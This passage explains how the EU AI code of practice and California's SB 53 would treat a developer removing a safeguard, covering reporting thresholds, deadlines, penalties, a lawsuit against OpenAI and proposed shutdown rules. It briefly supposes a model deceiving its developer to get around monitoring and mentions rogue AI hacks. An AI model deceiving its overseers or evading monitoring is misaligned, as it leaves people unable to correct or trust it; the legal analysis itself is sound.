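The EU code and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, both require reports of serious incidents, but neither would apply to an improper refund at the shop. The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, and it doesn't cover the systems that other companies build with those models. The act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, as the law firm Freshfields notes, but a refund agent probably isn't one. SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

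The rules matter more if one of those developers removes a safeguard from its own product and somebody gets hurt.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that requires a report | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model |
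| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, in the order of the harms above | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Exception for tests | None in the reporting commitment | Only for deception in an evaluation meant to elicit it |
| What the developer must explain | The chain of events, then the root cause, including any safeguards that failed | Why the incident qualifies, and a short description of it |

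Under the EU code, a developer would find it hard to leave a deliberate removal out of its incident report, because the removal would be part of the chain of events. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident, and the developer must keep its records for at least five years. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, with measures that include recalling a model.

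SB 53 would cover far fewer removals. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a removal that cost customers several million dollars probably would not require a report. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, even the attack on Hugging Face fell short of the threshold.

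The exception for evaluations is also narrow. If a developer removes a confirmation step to count improper payments, and the model unexpectedly deceives the developer to get around monitoring, the exception might not apply because the developer did not design the test to elicit deception. Even then, the developer would have to report the incident only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

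SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially misleading statements about doing so. A developer that promised a safeguard in its framework could break the law by quietly removing it for 1% of users, even if nobody got hurt. BillTrack50 (2025) puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million.

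General consumer law may apply more broadly. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company deliberately omitted or removed protections while testing its models and misled the public about the tests' safety. The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws and seeks $2,500 per violation plus any profits from the alleged conduct, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI responded that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The case concerns internal tests, but a company that removed a safeguard from paying customers after promising them protection could face a similar claim.

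California may also widen its AI safety rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November for broader incident reporting, independent safety testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would also need verified procedures for shutting down their own models. These proposals are not law. If California adopts them, developers will probably have to rehearse a shutdown, because a written procedure alone is little evidence that the shutdown works.
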